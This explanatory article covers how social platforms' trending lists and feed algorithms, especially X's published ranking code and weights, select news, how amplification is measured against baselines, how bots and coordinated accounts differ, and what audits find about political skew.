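# How trending lists, feed algorithms and bots shape the news people see, and whether it can be detected and corrected

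## What decides which news a citizen sees on a social platform?

Social platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023) let anyone publish, and they carry far more posts than any user could read. Software on each platform therefore selects a small share of them for each person. The news in that selection includes reports from newspapers and broadcasters, clips from those reports, commentary by people who don't work for a news organization, and sometimes messages from accounts whose owners pretend to be somebody else. What a citizen learns there about an election or an epidemic depends on this selection and on the people who try to influence it.

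A social platform selects posts separately for each user, and does so again whenever the user opens the app. A newspaper editor reads and compares the candidates too, but prints one front page for every reader, so anyone who dislikes the choice can see what it was and knows whom to blame. The platform's process is unusually visible on X, which has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces it step by step. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Statistical models predict how the user will react to each one. The software then removes posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, mixes the rest with advertisements, and shows the result to the user without an editor reviewing it.

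*Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) describes feeds, trending sections and push notifications as today's de facto gatekeepers. They respond to how popular a story is, how fast it is spreading and how densely people interact around it. An editor may lead with a dull story about pension law because readers ought to know it, but on a platform people have to react to that story before it can do well. Editors have always had owners, deadlines and prejudices too, and Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, a philosophical account of online public debate, warns that people who worry about platforms can forget how far public communication fell short of its ideals before platforms existed.

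Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports a survey of 5,166 US adults in late August 2026. In it, 59% said they get news from social media at least sometimes, up from 48% in 2021, including 26% who said often. Facebook is the most common source, with 40% of adults regularly getting news there, followed by YouTube (34%), Instagram (23%) and TikTok (20%). TikTok's share rose from 3% in 2020, while X's fell from 15% to 10%. Among adults under 30, 39% regularly get news on TikTok, compared with 4% of those aged 65 or over.

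These figures are self-reported, and people can get news on a platform without relying on it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*, a survey from December 2025, only 19% of US adults said they go to social media first for more information about a breaking event, while 36% go first to their preferred news organization and 28% to a search engine. People seem to run into news on social platforms more often than they go there to look for it. Researchers have studied X far more than the 10% figure would justify, because its posts were public and its data were easy to obtain for years. Their results may not carry over to Facebook or YouTube, where many more people get news.

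### Trending lists and personal feeds

A trending list is a public list of topics whose use has risen sharply on a platform. Many users, often everyone in a country, see the same list at the same time. A feed algorithm selects and orders posts for each user, so different users can see different posts. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

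Twitter's ranked feed showed users older posts with more likes than its chronological feed did. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten posts in each feed for 806 users in February 2023. The median post was about an hour and a half old and had 39 likes in the chronological feed, compared with 15 hours and 744 likes in the ranked feed.

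Someone who manipulates a trending list can reach everyone who looks at it, whereas feeds have to be manipulated user by user. A topic's presence on the list also suggests that many people are talking about it, even to users who never open a post on the topic. But the list is public, so journalists and researchers can monitor it. Outsiders cannot see what a feed showed a particular person unless that person lets them.

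### Amplification and its baseline

Critics of platforms often say that an algorithm "amplifies" some kind of content. Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* gives the common definition of amplification as reach beyond what the content would have had under some other, neutral baseline. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which baseline is neutral. Lazar compares a platform to a noticeboard outside a village shop. Putting up the board amplifies everyone who pins a notice to it, if the comparison is with a village that has no board. The answer for the same board changes if the comparison is with a board on which the notices hang in a different order.

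Twitter once had an unusually good comparison to hand. When it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the chronological one. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used that group to define an amplification ratio, which in plain terms is:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

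If 3% of the people with a ranked feed saw a senator's posts in a day, and 2% of the people with a chronological feed did, the amplification is 50%. Zero means equal reach, and a negative number means that ranking reduced reach. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) applies this measure to test accounts on X. AI agents run the accounts, each with a fixed political persona, and browse both feeds.

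A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, though many people treat it as a neutral baseline. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) gives the rule. Without any preference-based selection, the chance that a given view falls on a given account equals that account's posts divided by the posts of all the accounts in the pool. Suppose a user follows a newswire that posts 100 times a day and nine friends who each post once. The newswire fills 100/109 of the feed, or 92%. If visibility grew only with the square root of posting, its share would be 10/19, or 53%. When Pisani and colleagues fitted their model to retweets in the Italian public debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, they found that posting more brought more visibility, but less than in proportion. This is an estimate, because they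 had to infer what users saw from what users retweeted.

Ranking algorithms are usually judged against a chronological feed, which favors accounts that post often. This comparison can make an algorithm appear to suppress news. In the data of Milli and colleagues, posts by the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in participants' chronological Twitter feeds and 14 times in their ranked ones. Posts by *The New York Times* fell from 529 to 135. The researchers think a likelier explanation than suppression is that news outlets post more often than ordinary accounts, which raises their visibility in a chronological feed but not in a ranked one. The numbers are consistent both with ranking taking visibility away from Reuters and with the chronological feed giving it too much. Choosing between these descriptions requires a view about how much Reuters people ought to see.

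In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) ask "amplified relative to what?" and argue that the word is too loose for use in law. They point out that a chronological feed, one possible baseline, rewards frequent posters and has no defence against spam. On some platforms, such a feed hardly makes sense. A chronological list of every new YouTube video would be useless, and on Facebook someone would first have to decide whether to include posts from a user's groups and posts that the user's friends have commented on.

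Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* lists other baselines, including a feed of randomly selected items and an earlier version of the same system, and holds that no baseline is universally correct. For TikTok, *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses the rate at which automated test accounts saw videos matching their assigned interests before the feed began adapting to them. This baseline can show what personalization adds, but not whether the videos TikTok offers newcomers are already a slanted sample.

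Huszár and colleagues found that, even with the baseline fixed, amplification can look different for a party as a whole and for its politicians individually. Suppose two politicians each reach the same 100 people in the chronological group, and each reach 120 in a ranked group of equal size. Each has an amplification of 20%. If the 120 are the same people for both, the pair together also has 20%. If the two audiences don't overlap, the pair reaches 240 people instead of 100, so 20% for each politician and 140% for the pair are both correct. Users with a chronological feed also followed people with a ranked one and saw what those people passed on, so the baseline already reflected some of the algorithm's choices. The researchers expect that their ratios understate the effect for this reason.

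Lazar proposes a scale of amplification that doesn't need an imaginary alternative feed as a baseline. A post scores zero if it appears on nobody's shortlist and one if it is at the top of everybody's. The scale describes well what recommendation software does, but it measures how widely a platform distributes a post. Stray and colleagues object to this usage because "amplified" then means little more than "shown". The claim that an algorithm favours something still requires a comparison with a baseline.

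### Who is behind an account

Trending lists and ranked feeds both respond to what accounts do, so it matters who operates them. News coverage tends to call every suspicious account a bot, which groups together at least five cases. These differ in who posts and in what other users cannot see.

| Kind of account | Who does the posting | What other users cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | Mostly software, on its owner's instructions | Sometimes nothing, since many bots say what they are; otherwise, that no person is typing |
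| Human-run fake account | A person with an invented identity | Who that person is, and often who pays |
| Compromised account | An intruder in a real person's account | That the owner has lost control of it |
| Paid influencer | A real person, usually under a known name | The payment, unless the influencer discloses it |
| Openly organized supporter | A real member of a campaign, union or fan club | Nothing of importance |

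These types of account overlap. One employee with scheduling software can run fifty fake personas, writing some posts by hand and automating the rest. A compromised account may be run as a bot. Compromised accounts and influencers also have real histories and real followers, which new fake accounts lack, so they will pass a check on whether an account belongs to a real person.

Astroturfing, which means making a campaign look like spontaneous public support, can use any of the first four kinds. It can even use the fifth, if the organizers of a real supporters' club hide that a company is funding the club.

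### Automation, coordination and falsehood

Automation is about how an account posts, coordination is about whether accounts have arranged to act together, and falsehood is about what a post claims. Any of the three can occur without the others.

Automation, false information, coordination and disguised identity are separate things. A seismological institute's bot that posts the place and strength of each earthquake within minutes is automated, but it works alone and its posts are true. A man who misremembers when the polls close and tells his followers the wrong hour spreads false information without software or accomplices. Two thousand members of a nurses' union who agree to post the same hashtag at six in the evening to protest against a real pay cut are coordinating, but openly and without bots. If a political consultant hires forty people to pose as unconnected local residents and circulate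 an accurate report of a rival's conviction for fraud, most people would say that the public was deceived, even though the report is true and nothing was automated.

That last case deceives people about who is speaking and how many independent people care. Platforms and researchers therefore use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The nurses don't fit this definition because they coordinate openly. Di Marco and colleagues add that large numbers of users can also act alike without any plan, when a joke or a shocking event sets off a cascade of similar posts. An outside observer who sees a thousand accounts use the same phrase within ten minutes may be looking at a hired network, a fan club or people watching the same football match.

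Each method of checking detects one property and misses the rest. Software that looks for signs of automation will flag the earthquake account but miss the consultant's forty residents. A fact-checker will correct the man who gave the wrong closing time but find no error in the report of the conviction. A search for accounts that act in unison may well find the forty residents, but it would also pick up the nurses.

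### Skew, manipulation and correction

Is the selection skewed, meaning that some content gets more visibility than it would under a stated baseline? Is someone manipulating the selection by faking the signs of popularity it responds to? And what standard could be used to judge whether it has been corrected?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. A feed can be skewed without any manipulation if genuine users react more to some kinds of post and the ranking follows their reactions. Manipulation can also succeed without registering as skew. Suppose a network of fake accounts gains real followers and then posts a thousand times a day. Its posts fill those followers' chronological feeds, but its amplification there is zero by definition, because amplification is measured relative to a chronological baseline. If a ranked feed holds back some of the posts, amplification turns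 negative and the network appears to be suppressed. Fake likes that push a post up the ranked feed increase its amplification, but the measure can't separate the algorithm's contribution from that of the people who bought the likes.

The most modest standard for correction is the selection that the same software would have made if only genuine users' actions had counted. Meeting it removes the effect of manipulation but leaves the ranking rule and its skew unchanged. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which a user's feed must stay close to a baseline of content the user has agreed to see, and an auditor tests whether it does. Milli and colleagues asked participants which posts they wanted to see and built an experimental feed from the answers. Lazar argues that the way platforms distribute attention also needs a justification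 in terms of public life. He calls this a theory of communicative justice and argues that rules about free expression alone do not supply it. These standards can conflict. If a voter agrees to see only posts from one party and is content with them, the feed meets the standard of consent but is probably bad for a public that needs to argue about the same facts. Measuring bots or amplification cannot settle which standard to use.

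## How do trending lists and feeds choose what to show?

Platforms say little about how they calculate which topics are trending. Much more is known about how X ranks posts in its feed, especially since August 2026, when the company published the weight it gives each kind of reaction.

### How a topic gets onto a trending list

A list of the most-used terms on a platform would hardly change from one day to the next. Common words would fill it, followed by the names of big football clubs and famous singers. Trend detection therefore compares how often people use a term now with how often they usually use it. After users accused Twitter of keeping #wikileaks off its list, the company explained in *To Trend or Not to Trend* (2010) that a popular term can miss the list if conversation about it isn't growing fast enough compared with an average day.

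Platforms keep their production formulas secret, so the following score is only an illustration:

trend score = (current count − usual count) ÷ usual variation

The usual variation is how far the hourly count typically strays from its average. Suppose one term usually gets 50,000 mentions an hour, give or take 5,000, and this hour it gets 55,000. Its score is 5,000 ÷ 5,000, or 1. Another term usually gets 20 mentions, give or take 10, and this hour it gets 2,000. Its score is 1,980 ÷ 10, or 198. The second term trends, even though the first gained more than twice as many mentions.

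The second term still ranks higher under other assumptions about the variation. If people mentioned a term independently of each other, the variation would be roughly the square root of the usual count, or about 224 for the first term and 4.5 for the second. The scores would then be about 22 and 443.

This formula gives very rare terms high scores too easily. A term that usually gets one mention an hour, give or take one, scores 29 if thirty friends each use it once in an hour. A working system therefore needs a minimum volume, and it works better if it counts accounts rather than mentions, since one person can post the same word repeatedly, though this doesn't help if one person runs all the accounts. The designer must also choose what "usual" means. "Good morning" surges every day at about seven, so a sensible comparison is with the same hour on other days.

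If the second term stays at 2,000 mentions an hour for several weeks, its usual count rises to 2,000 and its score falls to about zero, although people are still discussing it a hundred times as much as before. A long war or a slow trial can drop off the list this way even if public interest has not fallen. The WikiLeaks complaint was probably about this effect. Users also see different lists because, according to X's help pages, the company by default tailors trends to a user's location, interests and followed accounts.

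### From millions of posts to a shortlist

Twitter, now X, first published parts of its feed code in March 2023. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released the code of a rebuilt system on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 20 January 2026, and that its owner, Elon Musk, had promised a new version every four weeks. The notes X (2026) published with the code record an update on 15 May, sixteen weeks after that release. A much larger update followed on 13 August.

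When a user opens the For You feed, the software first loads their recent history, such as what they liked, replied to or shared. It then collects candidate posts from two main sources. One component, called Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Another, called Phoenix, searches posts from everyone else.

Phoenix can't examine millions of posts closely each time somebody opens the app, so it uses a shortcut. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For example, if each list had only two numbers, a user might be (0.9, 0.1), one post (0.8, 0.3) and another (0.2, 0.9). The first post gets 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75 and the second gets 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27, so the first is the better match.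 In the real system, training sets the numbers, and they have no labels such as "interest in football" or "interest in cooking". The lists are also much longer. The small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers.

Besides old and already seen posts, the filters remove duplicates, the user's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report on the August release, gives the age limit as 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the same code, found that the limit depends on the post's source. According to the blog post, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35.

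X never scores a post that neither retrieval source picks up, though public arguments about the platform focus less on retrieval than on ranking.

### Predicted actions and the weighted sum

For each remaining candidate, a second Phoenix model, trained on users' past actions, estimates how likely this user is to take various actions. X lists fifteen in its May notes, including liking, replying, reposting, opening the author's profile, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted its design from Grok-1, an early model from its sister company xAI. A separate service classifies the content of posts, for instance as spam.

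The software then combines the predictions:

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

Actions that suggest the user wants the post have positive weights, and actions such as blocking have negative ones. Suppose a platform has to order two posts for one reader and uses just three weights, invented for this example: 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a block.

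| Post | Like | Reply | Block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper on a flood-defence plan | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0 = 0.20 |
| A stranger's jibe at the mayor | 6% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.06 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.36 |

The jibe goes first, even though this reader is more likely to like the newspaper's post. If the chance of a block were 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the jibe would score 0.06 and go second. The platform could also put the jibe second by halving the weight of a reply to 5, without any change in the reader, the posts or the predictions. The newspaper's post would then score 0.15 and the jibe 0.11.

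X has made a change of this kind. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note that a reply had a weight of 13.5 in the 2023 code and has 5 in the August 2026 release. The weight of a like was 0.5 both times, so a reply went from 27 times a like to 10 times. Even in 2023 the numbers didn't stay still for long. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that Twitter had already updated its file of weights once since releasing the code. Antipov gives the main weights as of August 2026:

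| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Clicking on an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
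| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight in this table by the predicted chance that this viewer will take that action, and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has received. A report is on average more than a thousand times rarer than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. For a viewer with a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012. Within hours of the table's release, many people divided the two weights (234 ÷ 0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct them.

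For the same reason, a small weight doesn't prove that X places little value on an action. An external link has a weight of 0.2. The effect on a newspaper that posts links to its own articles depends on that weight multiplied by how often people click on links, which may be much more often than they reply. Outsiders know the weight but not how often people click, so they can't calculate the effect.

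*A Like Is Worth 0.5* also reports a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, so 125 seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. For original posts, the weight of a reply rises from 5 to 20 when the author and the user follow each other. This helps friends whose posts the user tends to answer, but has very little effect for those the user reads without replying.

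A sum also lets one kind of reaction make up for the absence of another. With the August weights, ten extra percentage points of like probability are worth one extra point of reply probability, so a post that nobody will answer can still rank high if enough people will like it. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". They consider it a flaw because they class likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Their arithmetic is right, but their classification is rough, because X's list has a single probability for replies, which covers both careful corrections and hasty insults.

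### Adjustments after scoring

The transformer scores each candidate without reference to the others. The scores are therefore stable, so the system can store and reuse them if the user refreshes within three minutes. However, the scores don't account for repetition, such as when the five highest-scoring posts all come from the same author or tell the same story, so later steps have to deal with it.

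One ranking rule lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of posts by that author already placed. A newswire's fourth post needs nearly three times the raw score of a rival's first post to rank above it. In a chronological feed, the newswire would gain from every extra post.

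X reduces the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 25%. It applies the same reduction to replies and reposts from followed accounts, so only original posts from followed accounts avoid it. If the stranger's jibe in the example above had scored 0.36 on X, it would have dropped to 0.27 and still ranked above the newspaper's post.

The software can lift one post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed if the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. Antipov adds that the post must be less than a day old and that some of the settings vary between experimental groups of users. Another step spreads out similar posts.

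X applies its main safety rules only after this, and more strictly to posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. Some spam labels come from classifiers that X has tuned to catch nearly all spam, which means they also flag innocent posts. Such a label can keep a post out of strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see it. This can confuse the author, whose regular readers still respond while new ones stop arriving. The system selects 50 posts to show 35, to allow for removals at this stage. When it adds advertisements, it may also move ordinary posts so that no advertisement appears next to an unsavoury one.

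### What X's code leaves out

The January and May releases gave the formula without the weights. The August release added the weights and, Antipov reports, the production code for training and running Phoenix. It did not include the trained model. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists other gaps: the prompts for the service that classifies posts, some rule files, the advertising auction, the code that assembles a user's history, and several cut-off values, which X replaced with the placeholder 9.99.

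The most serious omission is the trained model. Anyone can now check that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but nobody outside the company can calculate which posts the model predicts a given user will reply to. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb from the system, which leaves most of the selection to the model's predictions. Reading the code could therefore reveal an explicit rule favouring a party, but not finding one is little evidence that the system is neutral. A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, makes this argument about the January release. A model that learns from what gets attention can acquire a political slant without anyone telling the programmers to add one.

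Bekavac and Mayer looked systematically for such gaps in an older X repository, last updated in 2025. Its roughly 615,000 lines of code were too many to read in full, so they started from the finished feed and traced each decision backwards until they either found its source or ran out of published code. They ran out 13 times because models, services, lists of labels or settings were missing. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. They also found 36 references to settings in leftover 2023 code, which an auditor would have wrongly reported as relevant gaps without checking that the newer system never runs that code.

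Their count doesn't apply to the 2026 repository, which is a different system, but in both cases outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Musk said on 15 July 2026 that X would release its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release did not fulfil that promise because it had blanked settings and lacked the model.

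### What TikTok, YouTube and Meta disclose

Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) criticizes X's January release but acknowledges that no other major social network has opened parts of its recommendation code. The others describe their systems in prose.

Meta's account is the closest to X's. Facebook (2021) explained that it estimates how likely a viewer is to take an action, such as liking a post, from characteristics of the post and of the viewer's relationship with its author. In its example, Juan often interacts with Saanvi and has engaged more with videos than with photos, so Saanvi's running video ranks above Wei's photo of a dog. In 2023 Meta added short public descriptions, called system cards, for various parts of Facebook and Instagram. These list the kinds of signal each part uses but don't include a formula that an outsider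 could run. Meta's system may also be changing. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that the company is working on merging large language models with its recommendation systems.

TikTok said in *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (2020) that it recommends videos based on a viewer's interactions, information about the video such as captions and sounds, and device settings such as language. Watching a longer video to the end counts for more than being in the same country as its creator. An account's follower count is not a direct factor, which helps explain how an unknown person's first video can reach a huge audience.

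Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), described YouTube's recommendation system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. One network narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred, and a second ranked those by expected watch time. The engineers chose watch time because ranking by clicks rewards misleading titles and thumbnails. YouTube has since said that it also uses surveys in which viewers rate what they watched. The paper is ten years old, so it is better evidence of the system's general design than of what YouTube does today.

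All four companies describe a system that finds candidate posts, predicts how users will react to them and ranks them. The weights given to each kind of reaction, and the resulting mix of posts, could differ a great deal between companies, but only X's weights are public.

### How an early lead grows

A ranked feed learns from reactions to posts it has already shown. If a post gets a good response early on, the feed shows it to more people, who can then respond too, so luck can matter a lot at the start.

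When a platform divides views in proportion to likes, a post can keep a lead it gained by luck. For example, two equally appealing posts might each have a 10% chance of a like per view. If the platform shows each one to 100 people, the expected result is ten likes each, but luck alone will produce a gap of six or more about one time in five. If the result is 13 to 7 and the platform divides the next 1,000 views in proportion to likes, the lucky post gets 650 of them and the other gets 350. The expected totals become 78 and 42 likes, so the lucky post still has 65% of the likes.

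If the platform gives the leading post a larger share of views than its share of likes, the lead grows. Suppose it divides views in proportion to the square of each post's likes. The lucky post then gets about 775 of the 1,000 views and ends the round with roughly 75% of all likes. In the next round, the same rule would give it about 90% of the views. Real feeds probably work more like this than like a proportional split, since people look at the top of a screen much more than at the bottom.

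X's scoring formula doesn't include the number of likes a post has, so the loop works indirectly there. A repost makes a post a candidate for the feeds of another set of followers. The model can also learn from early viewers' reactions what similar users will like. The May update included code that fetches engagement counts for candidate posts, though X doesn't say in its notes how much these counts affect the predictions. The places reserved for small accounts counteract the loop by giving posts some exposure before they have earned it.

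On a real platform, it's hard to tell whether a post spread because it was good or because it got ahead early, since each post has only one history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by releasing the same songs to several separate groups. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them for free. The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, so they chose independently. In the other eight, they also saw how many times each song had been downloaded, with counts that started at zero and included only their own group's downloads.

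The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different visitors. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download count was the only social signal. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column, which the eight social groups saw sorted from most to least downloaded, much like a chart or a ranked feed.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight social groups than in the independent one, with hits getting more downloads and flops getting fewer. The social groups also disagreed about which songs were the hits. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Appeal, measured by downloads in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Watts (2007), in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, gives the example of "Lockdown"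 by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 in appeal but came first in one social group and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about a 50% chance of finishing among the five most downloaded in a social group.

The Music Lab experiment is strong evidence that visible popularity can create more popularity, because random assignment rules out the possibility that some groups had different tastes. It's weaker evidence about news, because visitors were choosing between unknown songs and had almost no information except other people's choices, whereas a news reader may already trust a newspaper or care about a war. Everyone in a group also saw the same ranking, so the experiment resembles a trending list more than a personal feed. But a song could recover from a slow start over several weeks, while most news posts have only a day or two.

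## What do feeds show more of, and does it change political views?

Ranking by predicted reactions can skew a feed without any manipulation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of such ranking on X, including on people's politics. The polling company YouGov recruited 4,965 active US users for the experiment, which ran from July to September 2023. X let its users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological one called Following. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study.

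Some participants, 784 at the start and 599 at the end, also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Because the extension recorded both feeds for each person, the differences between the feeds can't come from different kinds of people choosing different feeds.

### Less news, more activists

Gauthier and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to sort the saved posts by account type and political leaning, and had people check the results.

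| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The biggest change is in posts from news outlets, which made up more than one in four posts in the chronological feed and about one in nine in the algorithmic feed. As with Reuters in Milli and colleagues' data, some of this gap probably comes from the baseline rather than the ranking. The experiment can't separate the two causes, but a user who switches to the algorithmic feed sees less news either way.

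The political lean is much smaller. The share of conservative posts rose by 2.5 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1.0. The sample was 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans, and liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the algorithmic feed. Among political posts only, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents combined.

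Part of the lean may be a by-product of showing less news. Posts from liberal outlets fell from 8.5% to 3.7% of the feed, and posts from conservative outlets fell from 3.2% to 1.3%. Both groups lost a little over half their share, but liberal outlets lost more percentage points because they started with a larger share. Activists gained on both sides, from 12.9% to 16.1% for liberals and from 8.4% to 11.0% for conservatives. Across outlets and activists combined, liberal sources lost 1.6 points and conservative sources gained 0.7. A ranking rule with no political preference could produce that result if it favoured activists over news outlets.

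### Divisive posts and what users say they want

Milli and colleagues asked the participants in their Twitter study how each post made them feel about their own political side and the other side. Compared with posts from the chronological feed, posts from the ranked feed made people feel better about their own side and worse about the other. The ranked feed also contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. The researchers conclude that the algorithm showed people more polarizing material than they would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow.

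The participants didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose for them. A ranking formula like X's can easily explain this, because it counts an angry reply as much as a grateful one. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what participants said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But this ranking may also have strengthened echo chambers, because participants were less keen to see posts from the other political side.

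These answers record how people felt right after reading a post. Because each person judged posts from both feeds, the answers are good evidence of what the algorithm selected. They are weak evidence of lasting attitudes, since annoyance with the other party can fade within a month.

### Audits of political lean

X's feed already leaned right before Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter. Huszár and colleagues found that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. They had access to a group of users whom Twitter had randomly assigned to chronological feeds, on a scale no outsider could match. The study measured how far politicians' posts reached but did not test whether they changed anyone's opinions.

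Outside researchers have to use volunteers, as Gauthier and colleagues did, or create their own accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* reports on 1,120 such accounts, which browsed X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. For every post, the language model GPT-4o determined whether someone with the account's assigned persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18.4% of the For You feed, a relative increase of 23%. The share of left-leaning posts showed no clear difference between the feeds. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and about 5.4% of the For You feed, a relative increase of 39%.

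The results behind these averages varied widely by persona. Toxic posts were amplified by 80% for left-leaning personas, with no clear increase for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts were amplified about as much for left-leaning personas (22%) as for right-leaning ones (24%). Right-leaning personas saw 17% fewer left-leaning posts, but left-leaning personas did not see more of them, so X was not simply showing people more of their own side.

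Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 test accounts during the same election. Ninety followed fixed lists of politicians and news outlets, and none of the 120 ever reacted to a post. Left-leaning accounts saw more of left-leaning commentators and less of right-leaning ones than accounts that followed both sides did, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. The study made this comparison because it looked at posts from strangers, which have no chronological baseline. Its result is compatible with the previous one, though the two seem opposite, because the baselines differ. A left-leaning account can see fewer conservative posts than a balanced account does and still see more of them than in its own chronological feed.

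Thirty of the test accounts followed nobody, so X had almost no information about them beyond a few randomly chosen interests. Among the 20 accounts that X showed them most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. A new user in the autumn of 2024 would probably have seen more from right-leaning accounts than from left-leaning ones. There's no particular reason to expect an even split, though. If conservative accounts were the most popular on X at the time, ranking by popularity alone would also have favored the right.

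Test accounts let researchers control exactly what the platform knows about a user, but the accounts are new and have no friends, and someone has to decide how they behave. A conservative retiree simulated by GPT-4o may click on different things than a real one. Both audits also ran around a presidential election. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits* tested the effect of some of the information X could see by changing an account's apparent age, gender or location while keeping the persona the same. On average, this made little difference. For particular personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they went in different directions.

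Whom people follow may matter more than how the algorithm ranks posts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) audited Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, shortly before Musk's changes. The algorithm affected how partisan and how reliable the election posts were, but these effects were small compared with the differences between accounts that followed left-leaning networks and those that followed right-leaning ones.

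TikTok users have much less control of this kind, because the app fills its For You feed almost entirely with recommendations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes 323 experiments with test accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did, while Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Much of that opposing content attacked Democrats. According to the team's account of the project, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the share of anti-Democratic videos was 14.2%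 for Democratic accounts, while the share of anti-Republican videos was 5.8% for Republican accounts.

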